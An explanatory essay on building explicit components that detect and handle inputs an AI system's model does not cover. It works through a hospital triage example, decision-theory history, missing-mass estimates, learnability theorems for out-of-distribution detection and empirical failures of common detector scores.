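# Building an explicit component into AI systems for what they cannot model

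## What does it mean for something to lie outside an AI system's model?

Every artificial intelligence (AI) system works from a model of its world, meaning the set of possibilities it can represent and the probabilities or scores it gives them. A spam filter's model has two possibilities, wanted and unwanted mail. A driverless car's software sorts what its cameras pick up into cars, cyclists, pedestrians and some other categories. Every model leaves some possibilities out, and an input is out-of-model when its true explanation is one of these. For example, a sofa lying on the motorway is out-of-model for driving software that has no category for furniture.

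Engineers can build a separate component for inputs that lie outside the system's model, such as a novelty detector, fallback or judgement module, or they can train the main system broadly and rely on sensible behaviour to emerge. Whether a separate component is possible or needed depends a good deal on what lies outside the model, which can be any of several quite different things.

### A triage program and the 41st disease

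Suppose a hospital runs a triage program that sorts patients among 40 known diseases. It reads a patient's temperature, blood values and symptoms and returns a probability for each disease. The 40 probabilities always add up to 1, even when a patient has a disease that is not one of the 40.

Suppose the program starts by treating all 40 diseases as equally likely and then applies Bayes' rule: it multiplies each disease's starting probability by the chance that the disease would produce these symptoms, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Disease 7 would produce this patient's symptoms once in ten thousand cases, and each of the other 39 once in ten million. The symptoms are very unlikely under all 40 diseases, but rescaling discards that information and gives disease 7 a probability of 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 39 × 0.0000001), or about 96 percent. The 41st disease started with a probability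 of zero, and zero times anything is zero, so no test result can raise it.

Two more ordinary kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse with this. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise, as when a thermometer reads half a degree too high or a patient with a cold looks a little more like one with influenza. More patient records do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would reduce. If disease 23 is on the list but the training records hold only six patients who had it, the program's probabilities for it will be unreliable, and six hundred more patients would make them more reliable. The distinction between the two holds only within a given model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes this point with a coin toss. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance,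 so what had looked like randomness would turn out to be missing knowledge.

The 41st disease fits neither description, since more records of the 40 listed diseases would not help the system identify it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) states the point mathematically. A learning algorithm searches a restricted set of hypotheses. The true probabilities are *p*, and *p̂* is the best approximation to them in the set. If the truth lies outside the set, the distance d(*p*, *p̂*) stays above zero, even with flawless training and unlimited data of the same kind, until someone corrects the assumptions. The paper, like some others, still classifies this error as epistemic uncertainty because it comes from ignorance.

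Standard tools can also mistake this error for noise. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of classifiers on the same task, then treat disagreement between them as epistemic uncertainty and the uncertainty within each one's predictions as noise. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that when all the classifiers come from too restricted a class, the error they share shows up as noise. The hospital's staff might then mistake it for a bad measurement and repeat the blood test. The paper adds that this problem disappears when the models are expressive enough, because a sufficiently large neural network can approximate practically any function. A larger network helps if the original was too simple to separate the 40 listed diseases, but it does not help with the 41st, because a network with 40 outputs has no output for that disease, whatever its size.

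Some questions would remain unsettled however long the list of diseases. Suppose two patients need the one free bed. Treatment would probably give one of them several more years of life, and would spare the other months of severe pain. The program may have diagnosed both correctly, with good instruments and plenty of data, but it lacks a scale for weighing years of life against pain, and it is not obvious that anyone has one.

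"Unmodelable" therefore has a weak and a strong sense. Something is unmodelable in the weak sense if this system's model does not cover it. The 41st disease may already be in textbooks of tropical medicine, and an engineer could easily add it to the list. Something is unmodelable in the strong sense if no model anyone could build would capture it. The bed may be an example, but a hospital can adopt a points system for such choices, and someone who believes there is a right way to set the points would deny that the case is unmodelable at all.

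### Seven kinds of intractable problem

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) makes finer distinctions. It lists seven ways in which a problem can be intractable, meaning that analytic techniques such as optimisation do not work on it. The right-hand column below shows how the weak and strong senses apply to the paper's definitions.

| Kind | What defeats analysis | Out of reach for whom? |
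|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | Conflicting values share no common scale. | Perhaps anyone |
| Transformative | The outcome changes the preferences by which one would judge it. | Perhaps anyone, as to which preferences should count |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list all the outcomes, or give them probabilities that are not arbitrary. | Perhaps anyone |
| Chaotic | Small differences at the start grow until prediction fails. | Anyone, for exact long-range forecasts; averages may stay predictable |
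| Non-stationary | The process changes over time, so probabilities learned from the past expire. | A given system, if the change follows some pattern; otherwise perhaps anyone |
| Out-of-distribution | The situation lies far beyond the available experience or data. | A given system |
| Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer would take infeasible amounts of computation. | Depends on the computer; for the largest problems, anyone |

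In the published version of the paper, Johnson and colleagues group the seven problems by what is missing. Incommensurable and transformative problems lack clear goals, the next four lack usable probabilities, and the last lacks computing power. Only the middle group involves a gap in the model's list or in its probabilities, and the rest can arise when the list is complete. A chess program can represent every legal position, yet no computer can search all the games. Likewise, both patients waiting for the bed may have common, listed diseases, so a component that looked for unusual inputs would flag neither of them.

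The out-of-distribution kind seems the easiest for engineers to handle, because someone else often has the missing experience. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a world-class cardiologist who, faced with a case outside her experience, consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. In machine learning, "out-of-distribution" often refers more broadly to any shift between the data a system trained on and the data it later receives. *Position* (2025), a paper on methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, treats such shifts as a part of that uncertainty separate from the model's own limits and from estimation errors. The separation is useful because a hospital in another climate may see the same 40 diseases in quite different proportions, which shifts the data without introducing a disease that isn't on the list.

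Radical uncertainty is harder to place, and it has a longer history.

### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

To explain why businesses make profits, the economist Frank Knight distinguished between two kinds of not knowing. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A gambler can calculate the odds of a fair die, and an insurer can work out the odds of a fire by counting past fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because his situation is so nearly unique that he has no group of similar cases to count. He still forms an estimate, and usually a second estimate of how far to trust the first. Knight attributes this to "judgment" or "intuition", and thinks very little can be said about how it works.

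Knight also makes two concessions that bear on machines. He grants that the distinction makes no difference to conduct in a single isolated decision. The manufacturer has to act as if on some odds or other, and so does a triage program that must send a patient somewhere. He also grants that even where nobody can group the situations, one can sometimes group the decisions of the same person, and people do learn roughly how far to trust a colleague across dissimilar problems. If that carries over to machines, engineers could measure how well a component handles surprises even though each surprise is unlike the last. Knight thought the method worked only within narrow limits.

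Later writers use "Knightian uncertainty" in a sense that does not quite cover the 41st disease. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, says it exists when people cannot assign probabilities to outcomes they can imagine. They know that A, B, C, D or E might happen but have little or no idea how likely each one is. The 41st disease would be a sixth outcome, F, that they had not imagined. Knight mentions something like it almost as an afterthought, when he writes of occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

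Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms underlie much of modern decision theory, started from the list of possible states of the world. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out no relevant aspect. In his example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. There are two states, one where the sixth egg is good and one where it is rotten. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, Savage says there are four states, one for each combination of egg and culinary fact. Engineers use the same remedy when they add a line to the list, and it works for any ignorance the cook can put into words.

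Savage did not think anyone could plan for everything. That would mean choosing one policy for a whole life in light of every possible state, which he calls "utterly ridiculous"; even planning a picnic this way would be too much. So people confine themselves to small worlds, which are simple enough to survey completely before acting. He says he cannot formulate criteria for choosing these worlds, and suspects that the choice is a matter of judgement and experience. The term "large world" later came to mean one that nobody can survey in advance.

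His small worlds are gentler simplifications than the triage program's list. "The brown egg is rotten" lumps together 2,048 states of a box of a dozen eggs, one for each possible condition of the other eleven. It loses detail, but every state still falls under some description. A list of 40 diseases drops a state outright, which Savage suggests may be useful where a person regards the state as virtually impossible. Even the gentler simplification can mislead. Savage reads probabilities off a person's choices between bets, and he shows that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still yield the wrong ones. If *h* is a better prize than *g*, the small world's probability for an event *B* is

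Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where P is the probability in the larger world and E(h − g) is the average advantage of one prize over the other. Whenever that advantage is unusually large under *B*, for reasons the small world leaves out, Q overstates the chance of *B*. Nothing inside the small world looks inconsistent.

The economist Ken Binmore thinks later theorists forgot that Savage's theory was restricted to small worlds and came to treat it as the rational way to decide everything. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) argues that science is a large world, in which people cannot even guess what states future theories will need. No one in Newton's time could have modelled a photon being in two places at once, and nobody blames him for failing to consider it. But physicists did eventually build that model, so at least some of what looks unmodelable in the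 strong sense is so only for a while.

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of AI in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*. They claim that the field largely overlooks robustness to a qualitatively unknown future in an open world, and that its main formalisms leave out Knightian uncertainty.

### What an explicit component would do

A component is explicit if someone designed it for out-of-model inputs and it has its own inputs, outputs and tests. In the hospital example, it might be a separate detector that takes the patient's symptoms and the 40 probabilities, scores how likely it is that the patient's disease is not on the list, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Its developers can test it on its own by counting how often it misses patients with unlisted diseases and how often it raises false alarms for patients with listed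 diseases.

Emergent handling has no explicit component. A large system trained on most of the medical literature may report that a case is unlike anything it knows, though nobody built a part to do this. That might work as well as an explicit component, or better, but nobody can separate the ability from the rest of the system to test it. Johnson and colleagues doubt that machines will learn from experience alone when their own methods fit a problem, and suggest explicit modules among other remedies. Extending the list to 41 diseases would not count as an explicit component either, because a 42nd disease would still lie outside the model.

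Such a component could have up to four jobs:

- **Notice** that the patient falls outside the list.
- **Decide** whether the program should answer anyway, abstain (decline to answer) or defer (pass the patient to a doctor).
- **Act**, for instance through a fallback, a simple behaviour that staff checked beforehand, such as a side room and standard infection precautions.
- **Learn**, so that the tenth patient with the new disease gets a diagnosis.

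A system can do one of these jobs without doing the others. A smoke alarm only detects smoke, while a rule that isolates every feverish traveller acts without detecting any limit in the model. Each job also suits some cases better than others. Learning is the natural remedy for the 41st disease, but there may be nothing to learn about the bed. A cautious fallback could help in a situation nobody had listed, because a patient can be moved to the side room without a diagnosis, but it would be useless for a patient who needs a specific drug within the hour. The question is therefore which of these jobs engineers can build into a system, and for which kinds of case.

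## Can a program compute anything about what its model leaves out?

A component for handling inputs outside the model can seem contradictory, because the component is also a program with its own model, which will leave things out too. Handling those would take a second component, whose gaps would require a third, and so on without end.

### The regress argument

The argument succeeds against any component that handles omissions by listing them. If the hospital adds the 41st disease to its triage program, the 42nd is still missing. But a component can also use the description "a disease that is not on the list", which covers every disease the list omits. This description doesn't identify the illness or a drug that would help, but it is enough for some purposes, such as deciding to move the patient to a side room.

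The regress returns when the component has to pick out the patients who fit the description. It has only their temperatures, blood values and symptoms, and some unlisted disease will look just like influenza on all of them. Suppose 10 patients in 2,000 have an unlisted disease and a detector catches 6. A second detector, which uses travel history, catches 2 of the other 4. A third might catch one of the last 2 or neither. Adding detectors can't guarantee that every such patient is caught, but the first two caught 8 who would otherwise have gone home with a confident wrong diagnosis. Whether that is worth the false alarms is a practical question, and the regress argument has no bearing on it.

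So the argument shows that no component covers everything. It would show that no component helps only if partial cover were no better than none, but vaccines and seat belts help even though their protection is partial. The argument is stronger for things that are unmodelable in the strong sense. If no model could capture how to weigh years of life against months of pain, no component will do the weighing either. Even then, a component might detect that two patients need the same bed and call a doctor.

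How useful the component can be depends on how much a program can work out about the missing possibilities without describing each one. The easiest thing to work out is how common they are.

### Counting diseases that have not turned up yet

Suppose the hospital drew up its list from its own records of 2,000 patients with confirmed diagnoses. These patients had 40 different diseases between them, and 10 of those diseases appeared exactly once. The chance that the next patient has a disease not yet recorded is called the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the kinds not yet seen.

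Whichever of the 2,000 patients arrived last, her disease was new to the hospital only if none of the other 1,999 had it. This could be true only of the 10 patients whose diseases were seen once. If the order of arrival makes no difference, each patient was equally likely to have come last, so the chance that the last patient brought a new disease was about 10/2,000, or 0.5 percent. The chance is practically the same for patient 2,001.

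The algebra is short. Let disease *i* have probability pᵢ, and let *N* be the number of patients. The chance that none of them has disease *i* is (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ, so the expected missing mass is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ.

The expected number of diseases seen exactly once, n₁, is

Σ N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹.

Dividing the second expression by *N* gives the expected missing mass after N − 1 patients. So we can estimate the missing mass as n₁/N, called the Good–Turing estimate, without knowing the individual probabilities or how many diseases remain unseen. Alan Turing noticed during his wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park that counts of the kinds seen once, twice and so on could be used for this sort of estimate, and his assistant I. J. Good published on it in 1953. Statisticians later used related methods to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew, and others have linked facts that appear once in a training text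 to false statements by language models.

The estimate is rough when n₁ is small. A count of 10 could easily have been 7 or 13, which would have given 0.35 or 0.65 percent. The estimate also needs confirmed diagnoses from outside the program, because the program assigns every patient to one of the 40 diseases and so never outputs a new one.

A more serious limitation is that the estimate assumes future cases will resemble the recorded ones. Hospital records from 2018, for example, contained no information about Covid-19. The 0.5 percent covers only rare diseases that already existed when the records were made. The estimate can also fail when the diseases in circulation stay the same, if cases come in clusters. If patients always arrived as couples who shared an illness, no disease would be recorded exactly once, so the estimate would be zero even if every tenth couple had a disease that was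 not yet in the records.

The estimate also depends on how finely doctors classify diseases. If they recorded each strain of influenza separately, more kinds would appear only once and the estimate would rise. If they classified every patient as a separate kind, n₁ would equal *N* and the estimate would be 100 percent. Knight's manufacturer is close to this extreme. The formula would correctly predict that his next decision will also be new, but that prediction would be of no use to him.

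There is an older way to put a number on novelty, and it bears more directly on the regress argument. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, takes up the problem of "an outcome for which no slot has been provided". He distinguishes it from observing something one had thought of and judged impossible, since here nobody had considered the possibility at all. In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for such cases but gave no clear justification. Zabell describes it with an urn that holds a black ball. Whoever draws a coloured ball puts it back with another of the same colour. Whoever draws the black ball puts it back with a ball of an entirely new colour. If the black ball has weight θ, each coloured ball has weight 1 and the urn starts with no coloured balls, the chance of a new colour after *N* draws is

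θ / (N + θ).

Zabell shows that this rule is less arbitrary than it looks. Someone who does not know what kinds exist cannot assign probabilities to sequences such as "influenza, measles, influenza". But they can record just which observations belong together, for example that patients 1 and 7 had the same disease and patient 2 had a different one. This record is a partition of the patients into groups, and one can assign probabilities to partitions before knowing what any group is. If those probabilities depend only on the sizes of the groups, a theorem by the mathematician John Kingman gives every way of assigning them. The standard choice for someone with little information then leads to De Morgan's rule.

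For the hospital, adding up θ/(N + θ) over the first 2,000 patients gives the expected number of different diseases. The sum is 40 when θ is about 7, so the chance that the next patient brings a new disease is 7/2,007, or 0.35 percent. This is close to the Good–Turing figure, given how uncertain both are. But the urn model also assumes that new diseases become steadily rarer as the records grow.

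The same distinction holds in the theory of rational choice. Schipper's *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* considers a decision maker who is unaware of the objects she will sample. She cannot have beliefs about particular objects she has never conceived of, but she can have beliefs about whether the next object will be novel and how frequent the objects she does not yet know will be.

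That answers the charge of contradiction, because a program can represent the possibility of something new without representing the particular new thing.

### "None of the above" as a hypothesis

In Zabell's setting the observer sees directly which kind has turned up, but a doctor usually sees only symptoms and has to infer the disease. The triage program does this with Bayes' rule, which can never raise the probability of the 41st disease above its starting value of zero. An obvious repair is to add "none of the above" to the list and give it a starting probability above zero. Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis, and Abner Shimony proposed it in 1970 to keep Bayesian reasoners open-minded.

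The hospital can get a starting probability for the catch-all from its records, namely the 0.5 percent. Bayes' rule also needs a likelihood, the chance that a patient with an unlisted disease would have these particular symptoms. Call it *x*. For the patient in the earlier example, whose symptoms pointed to disease 7, the corresponding chance averages about 0.0000026 over the 40 listed diseases. The probability that the patient has an unlisted disease is then

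0.005x / (0.005x + 0.995 × 0.0000026).

If *x* is 1 in 100, this comes to about 95 percent. If *x* is 1 in 10,000, it is about 16 percent, and if *x* is 1 in 10 million, about 0.02 percent. The records do not determine *x*, so the answer can be almost anything. The catch-all covers every disease not on the list, so *x* is an average over all of them, weighted by how common each one is. Imaginable diseases range from those that would always produce these symptoms to those that never would. Without knowing the diseases or their weights, nobody can compute the average.

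An engineer can stipulate how likely symptoms are under an unlisted disease, for instance by treating all combinations as equally likely. That may work fairly well, and some practical detectors rely on a similar assumption. But it turns "none of the above" into another specific model, which will be wrong about some diseases.

Shimony preferred not to give the catch-all a numerical probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn developed his idea into open-minded Bayesianism, which has two forms. The "vocal" form keeps the catch-all in every formula but writes its starting probability and its likelihood as unknown symbols. The "silent" form drops the catch-all and makes every probability conditional on the truth being on the list. The triage program's 96 percent for disease 7 would then mean "96 percent, if it is one of the 40". Both forms preserve the relative probabilities of the listed diseases, so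 disease 7 remains a thousand times as probable as disease 8, whatever *x* may be.

Their main example is a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant. She assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20 percent chance if it does not. All five tests come back positive. The chance of that is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for a careless one, so the results strongly favor a careless kitchen. The inspector then thinks of a third explanation, that her test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. She separates this hypothesis from the catch-all, gives it a starting probability, and leaves the ratio between the probabilities of the two old hypotheses unchanged. If all three hypotheses start out equally probable, contaminated strips end up 3,125 times as probable as a careless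 kitchen.

The formalism covers what happens after she has thought of the strips, but Wenmackers and Romeijn don't model when she should start looking for another explanation. A low probability under every listed hypothesis is a natural trigger, but it needs care because any sufficiently detailed observation is improbable. Five positives are suspicious partly because five clean dishes were much more probable, and even a careless kitchen would have produced them about a third of the time.

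Open-mindedness can also keep a Bayesian from learning to predict well. Under suitable conditions, an ordinary Bayesian whose list of hypotheses includes the true one will eventually predict as well as someone who knew it from the start. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the proposal by Wenmackers and Romeijn loses this guarantee, because false hypotheses could be added endlessly, each tailored to the data already in hand. In the hospital, someone might respond to every odd case by inventing a new disease that fits all the past cases perfectly but doesn't help predict the next one. The paper restores a somewhat different version of the guarantee by not letting a new hypothesis gain support from old evidence. This would protect the hospital against invented diseases, but the inspector would have to test more dishes before she could blame her strips.

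### Actions nobody has thought of

A model can also leave out actions. The triage program might only be able to admit a patient, isolate her or send her home, when the best action is to send a blood sample to a laboratory that the program has no record of. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) work out when a decision maker can overcome this kind of gap. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards.

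A decision maker who tries the actions she knows will run into new states and can learn about them, so unknown states cause little trouble. Unknown actions are harder to handle because she cannot try an action she is unaware of. Halpern and colleagues represent the search for new actions as a special action called "explore", which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. The function D(j, t) gives the probability that the *t*-th attempt succeeds if *j* actions remain to be found and all earlier attempts in that state have failed.

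The result depends on the sum of D(1, t) over all attempts, where exactly one action remains to be found. If the sum is infinite, the decision maker can learn to act nearly optimally. If it is finite, and no single attempt is certain to succeed, then no method can guarantee this. In their example the chance on attempt *t* is 1/(t + 1)², so it is a quarter at first, then a ninth, then a sixteenth. The chance of still having found nothing after *t* attempts is

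(t + 2) / (2(t + 1)),

which is 75 percent after one attempt, 55 percent after ten, and never as low as 50 percent. This holds even if the decision maker knows that exactly one action is missing and how much it would pay. By contrast, if the chance on attempt *t* is 1/(t + 1), the chance of having found nothing after *t* attempts is also 1/(t + 1), which falls towards zero.

Which case applies depends on the search. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone gets closer with every spot she rules out, while someone looking for a proof may reasonably lose hope as attempts fail. Testing actions at random from a finite set gives a constant chance of discovery each time, so the sum of those chances is infinite. Halpern and colleagues put learning to fly a model helicopter in this group because engineers can divide its controls into finitely many settings.

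They also give an algorithm, URMAX, that succeeds whenever success is possible. It treats anything it has not tried often enough as though it led to the highest possible reward, which pushes it to try things. It applies the same optimism to exploring, up to a limit K₀, the smallest number of attempts for which

D(1, 1) + … + D(1, K₀) ≥ ln(4N/δ).

Here *N* is the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With 10 states, a δ of 5 percent and a 1-in-100 chance of success on each attempt, URMAX explores each state up to 669 times before it gives up there. Its total learning time depends on how fast the sum grows. Logarithmic growth is fast enough for learning in polynomial time, but much slower growth makes the time exponential. In that case, Halpern and colleagues advise having human engineers design a robot's actions rather than relying on the robot to discover them.

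This does compute something about what lies outside the model, but it depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the decision maker knows the function *D*, and it is unclear where a hospital would get one for treatments nobody has thought of. The second is that exploring never changes the state, but a patient may get worse while the staff look for other options, and an experiment can do irreversible harm.

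### When a detector can and cannot learn

From the Good–Turing estimate, the hospital might expect about 10 patients with unrecorded diseases among the next 2,000, but the estimate can't be used to identify them. That requires a detector, and the theoretical results on how well a detector can learn to identify such patients are less encouraging.

In the usual formulation of the problem, a detector trains only on ordinary inputs. It then receives a mixture in which a fraction α of the inputs are novel, and it has to label each one ordinary or novel. Its error rate combines misses and false alarms. Detection is learnable for a collection of possible worlds if a single method, given enough training data, gets close to the lowest achievable error in all of them.

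Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that this is impossible if the collection includes every possible world. The difficulty is that patients with listed and unlisted diseases can have the same readings. Suppose a certain combination of readings occurs in 2 percent of patients with listed diseases and 40 percent of patients with unlisted ones. If unlisted diseases make up 0.5 percent of cases, a patient with these readings probably has a listed disease, because 0.995 × 0.02 is about ten times 0.005 × 0.4. If they make up 10 percent, the patient probably has an unlisted one. The best label therefore depends on α, the share of cases that are unlisted diseases, which can't be estimated from training data that contain only patients with listed diseases.

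A missing-mass estimate would help here because it supplies a value for α. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) treats α as known and notes that detection can then be learnable even in some worlds where in-distribution and OOD data overlap. The detector still makes errors where they overlap, but its error rate can come close to the lowest possible.

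Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem, which holds even in worlds where no input could be both ordinary and novel. It applies to detectors that choose from a set of rules with finite VC dimension, a measure of the set's complexity. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees learning, and Fang and colleagues had earlier conjectured that something similar would hold for detection whenever a perfect rule was available. Garov and Chaudhuri disprove the conjecture with a simple family of worlds. In each world, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the only novel input is one particular number that never occurs as an ordinary input. No finite sample of ordinary inputs is enough to identify that number.

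They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, named after a classic result that no learning method works well on every problem. Suppose there are 6,000 possible symptom profiles, and someone picks 4,000 at random to be the ordinary ones, leaving 2,000 novel. A detector then trains on 2,000 ordinary patients, whose data cover at most 2,000 profiles. Of the remaining 4,000 or more, 2,000 are novel and the rest are ordinary, and the training data provide no way to distinguish them.

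If the detector labels all the unfamiliar profiles novel, it raises a false alarm on at least half of the ordinary patients, for an error rate of at least (1 − α)/2. If it labels them all ordinary, it misses every novel patient, for an error rate of α. Labelling some one way and some the other does no better on average. So for any detector there is a world in which its expected error is at least the smaller of the two,

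min{α, (1 − α)/2}.

More training patients do not help, because the same argument works with proportionally more profiles. Whenever fewer than a third of inputs are novel, the smaller number is α. A detector that never raises an alarm also has an error rate of α, so no detector can do better than that in the worst case.

The proof assumes that a profile's status cannot be inferred from its neighbours. A patient with a temperature of 38.4 could be ordinary while one with 38.5 and otherwise identical readings is novel. Real data usually have more structure, and Garov and Chaudhuri show that several kinds of structure make detection learnable. In each setting below, no input can be both ordinary and novel.

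| What one assumes | A detector that then works | Can one say in advance how much data is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Novel inputs always lie more than a known distance from ordinary ones. | Accept anything within that distance of a training example. | Yes, if ordinary inputs lie within a region of known maximum width. |
| The density of ordinary inputs, or of novel ones, changes only gradually, at a known maximum rate. | For gradual ordinary density, accept regions where training examples are dense. For gradual novel density, accept small zones around the examples. | Yes, under the same condition. |
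| Ordinary inputs have a density and fill a region without dents or holes. | Accept anything that lies between training examples. | No, although the detector succeeds eventually. |

As long as the assumption holds, the detectors in the first and last rows never miss a novel input, because they accept only inputs that must be ordinary. Their only errors are false alarms, which become rarer as the training examples cover more of the ordinary inputs.

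Fang and colleagues also find that detection is learnable when there are finitely many possible inputs, ordinary and novel inputs don't overlap, and the detector's set of rules is rich enough to include nearly every way of dividing the inputs. Digital photographs satisfy the first condition, since each has a fixed number of pixels with a fixed number of values, but there are so many possible photographs that the result is of little practical help. A more realistic setting has only finitely many candidate distributions of ordinary data. If the inputs are also bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each candidate, a single rule comes close to the best possible result both on the ordinary data and on every kind of novelty that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different detection algorithms, rather than one expected to work everywhere.

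Someone therefore has to supply the assumption, and the training data cannot fully check it. Data from a thousand ordinary patients may show how such patients cluster, but not how far from them the next new disease will lie. A doctor who knows tropical medicine might have a good idea of that distance, at least for diseases already in her textbooks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors do better than one would expect from the theorems because real data and research benchmarks often have helpful structure of this kind. The theorems also concern a detector's performance in the worst world in the collection. Diseases are not chosen to defeat a hospital's detector, so its average performance could be much better, but nobody has yet developed a comparable theory for the average case.

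## How could a component notice that an input falls outside the model?

Since no theory predicts how well a detector will do on average, engineers build detectors and test them, mostly on photographs. They train a neural network to sort photographs into certain classes, then show it photographs from other classes, which researchers call outliers, as stand-ins for out-of-model inputs.

### Setting the threshold

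The hospital could set its detector's alarm threshold by scoring 1,000 past patients with listed diseases and choosing the value that only 50 of them exceed. About 5 percent of future patients with listed diseases would then trigger false alarms, which is the usual rate in research. This method needs no examples of unlisted diseases, but it can't show how many of them the detector will miss, because that depends on the scores those diseases would get.

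Lowering the threshold catches more outliers but causes more false alarms. Plotting the share of outliers caught against the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. Researchers often report the area under this curve, or AUROC, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen outlier has a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen ordinary input. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

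### Scores from a network trained on ordinary inputs

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own output. For each class *k* the network computes a raw score fₖ, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

The alarm score is 1 − max pₖ, which is high when no class has a high probability. The energy score uses the logits before this rescaling:

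−log Σₖ exp(fₖ).

With three classes, the logits 10, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as the logits 2, −6 and −7, including 99.95 percent for the first class. The energy scores are about −10 and −2, so the second input seems more likely to fall outside the model. Rescaling the logits into probabilities discards information about how well any class fits, as it did when the triage program gave disease 7 a probability of 96 percent. The energy score keeps some of that information.

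Other detectors look at an earlier stage of the network. Before computing logits, the network turns the input into a list of numbers, *z*, called features. An engineer can work out the average features μ_c of each class *c* and a matrix Σ that describes how much the features vary, and vary together, within classes. The Mahalanobis distance then gives the alarm score

min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

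With a single feature, the score is the squared number of standard deviations to the nearest class average. If patients with influenza average 39 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, a temperature of 41 is four standard deviations away and scores 16. If the standard deviation were 2, the same temperature would score only 1.

Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble gives a third kind of score. Engineers calculate it from the entropy of each network's probabilities, H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. For any ensemble,

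H(average of the p's) = average of the H(p)'s + disagreement.

The left side is usually interpreted as total uncertainty, the first term on the right as aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two networks each assign 50 percent to influenza and 50 percent to measles. The total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If instead one network assigns 100 percent to influenza and the other assigns 100 percent to measles, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is disagreement, so the alarm score is high.

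A generative model learns the probability p(x) of each input among ordinary ones, without needing classes. Its alarm score is −log p(x), so rare kinds of input cause alarms.

### What the scores measure

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that none of these scores measures whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. A low top probability shows that the network's output does not favour any one of the listed classes. A large distance shows that the input's features are unusual. Disagreement between networks shows that the training data did not fully determine their weights, and a low p(x) shows that the input is rare among ordinary ones. Each of these can be true of an ordinary input and false of an outlier.

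The scores can still be useful, just as a thermometer helps detect infection without measuring it, because fever and infection often occur together. Their usefulness depends on how often they match the truth, and a series of experiments by Li and colleagues shows that they can fail badly.

In one experiment, a network learned to classify photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy and was then shown dogs. Many features that separate a cat from an aeroplane or a truck also fit a dog, and nothing in the training rewarded the network for telling cats from dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Scores based on logits can't recover the difference either, because the network computes its logits from the same features. In a second network, trained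 on cars and trucks, the predictions for dogs were about as confident as those for trucks.

These networks are tiny and have few classes, but the problem also appears at a larger scale. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on three collections of outliers. At the threshold that gives 5 percent false alarms, the highest-probability score missed 66.5 percent of outliers on average. The energy score and two similar scores each missed over 60 percent. The scores do carry information, since a detector that flagged 5 percent of inputs at random would miss 95 percent of outliers.

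Ordinary inputs cause errors too. If a photograph of a desk shows a keyboard, a mouse and a mug, all ImageNet classes, the network spreads its probability among them. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 0.6 for distinguishing such photographs from outliers.

Similar failures occurred in a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The network failed to flag as unfamiliar at least 95 percent of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions. This failure is less worrying because the same three answers apply to the caption pairs, so the network may well have classified many of them correctly.

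Sometimes nothing in the input shows that it falls outside the model. Galici, Käser and colleagues (2023), in *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, give a hypothetical example of software that predicts which students will pass a mathematics course. Most students in its records already knew a lot of mathematics and spent little time on the course videos, so little viewing became a sign of success. A struggling student who also watches few videos gets a high predicted chance of passing, and the teachers do not step in. The student's recorded behaviour is ordinary, and the software does not record the prior knowledge that sets this student apart, so a detector using the same records would find nothing unusual.

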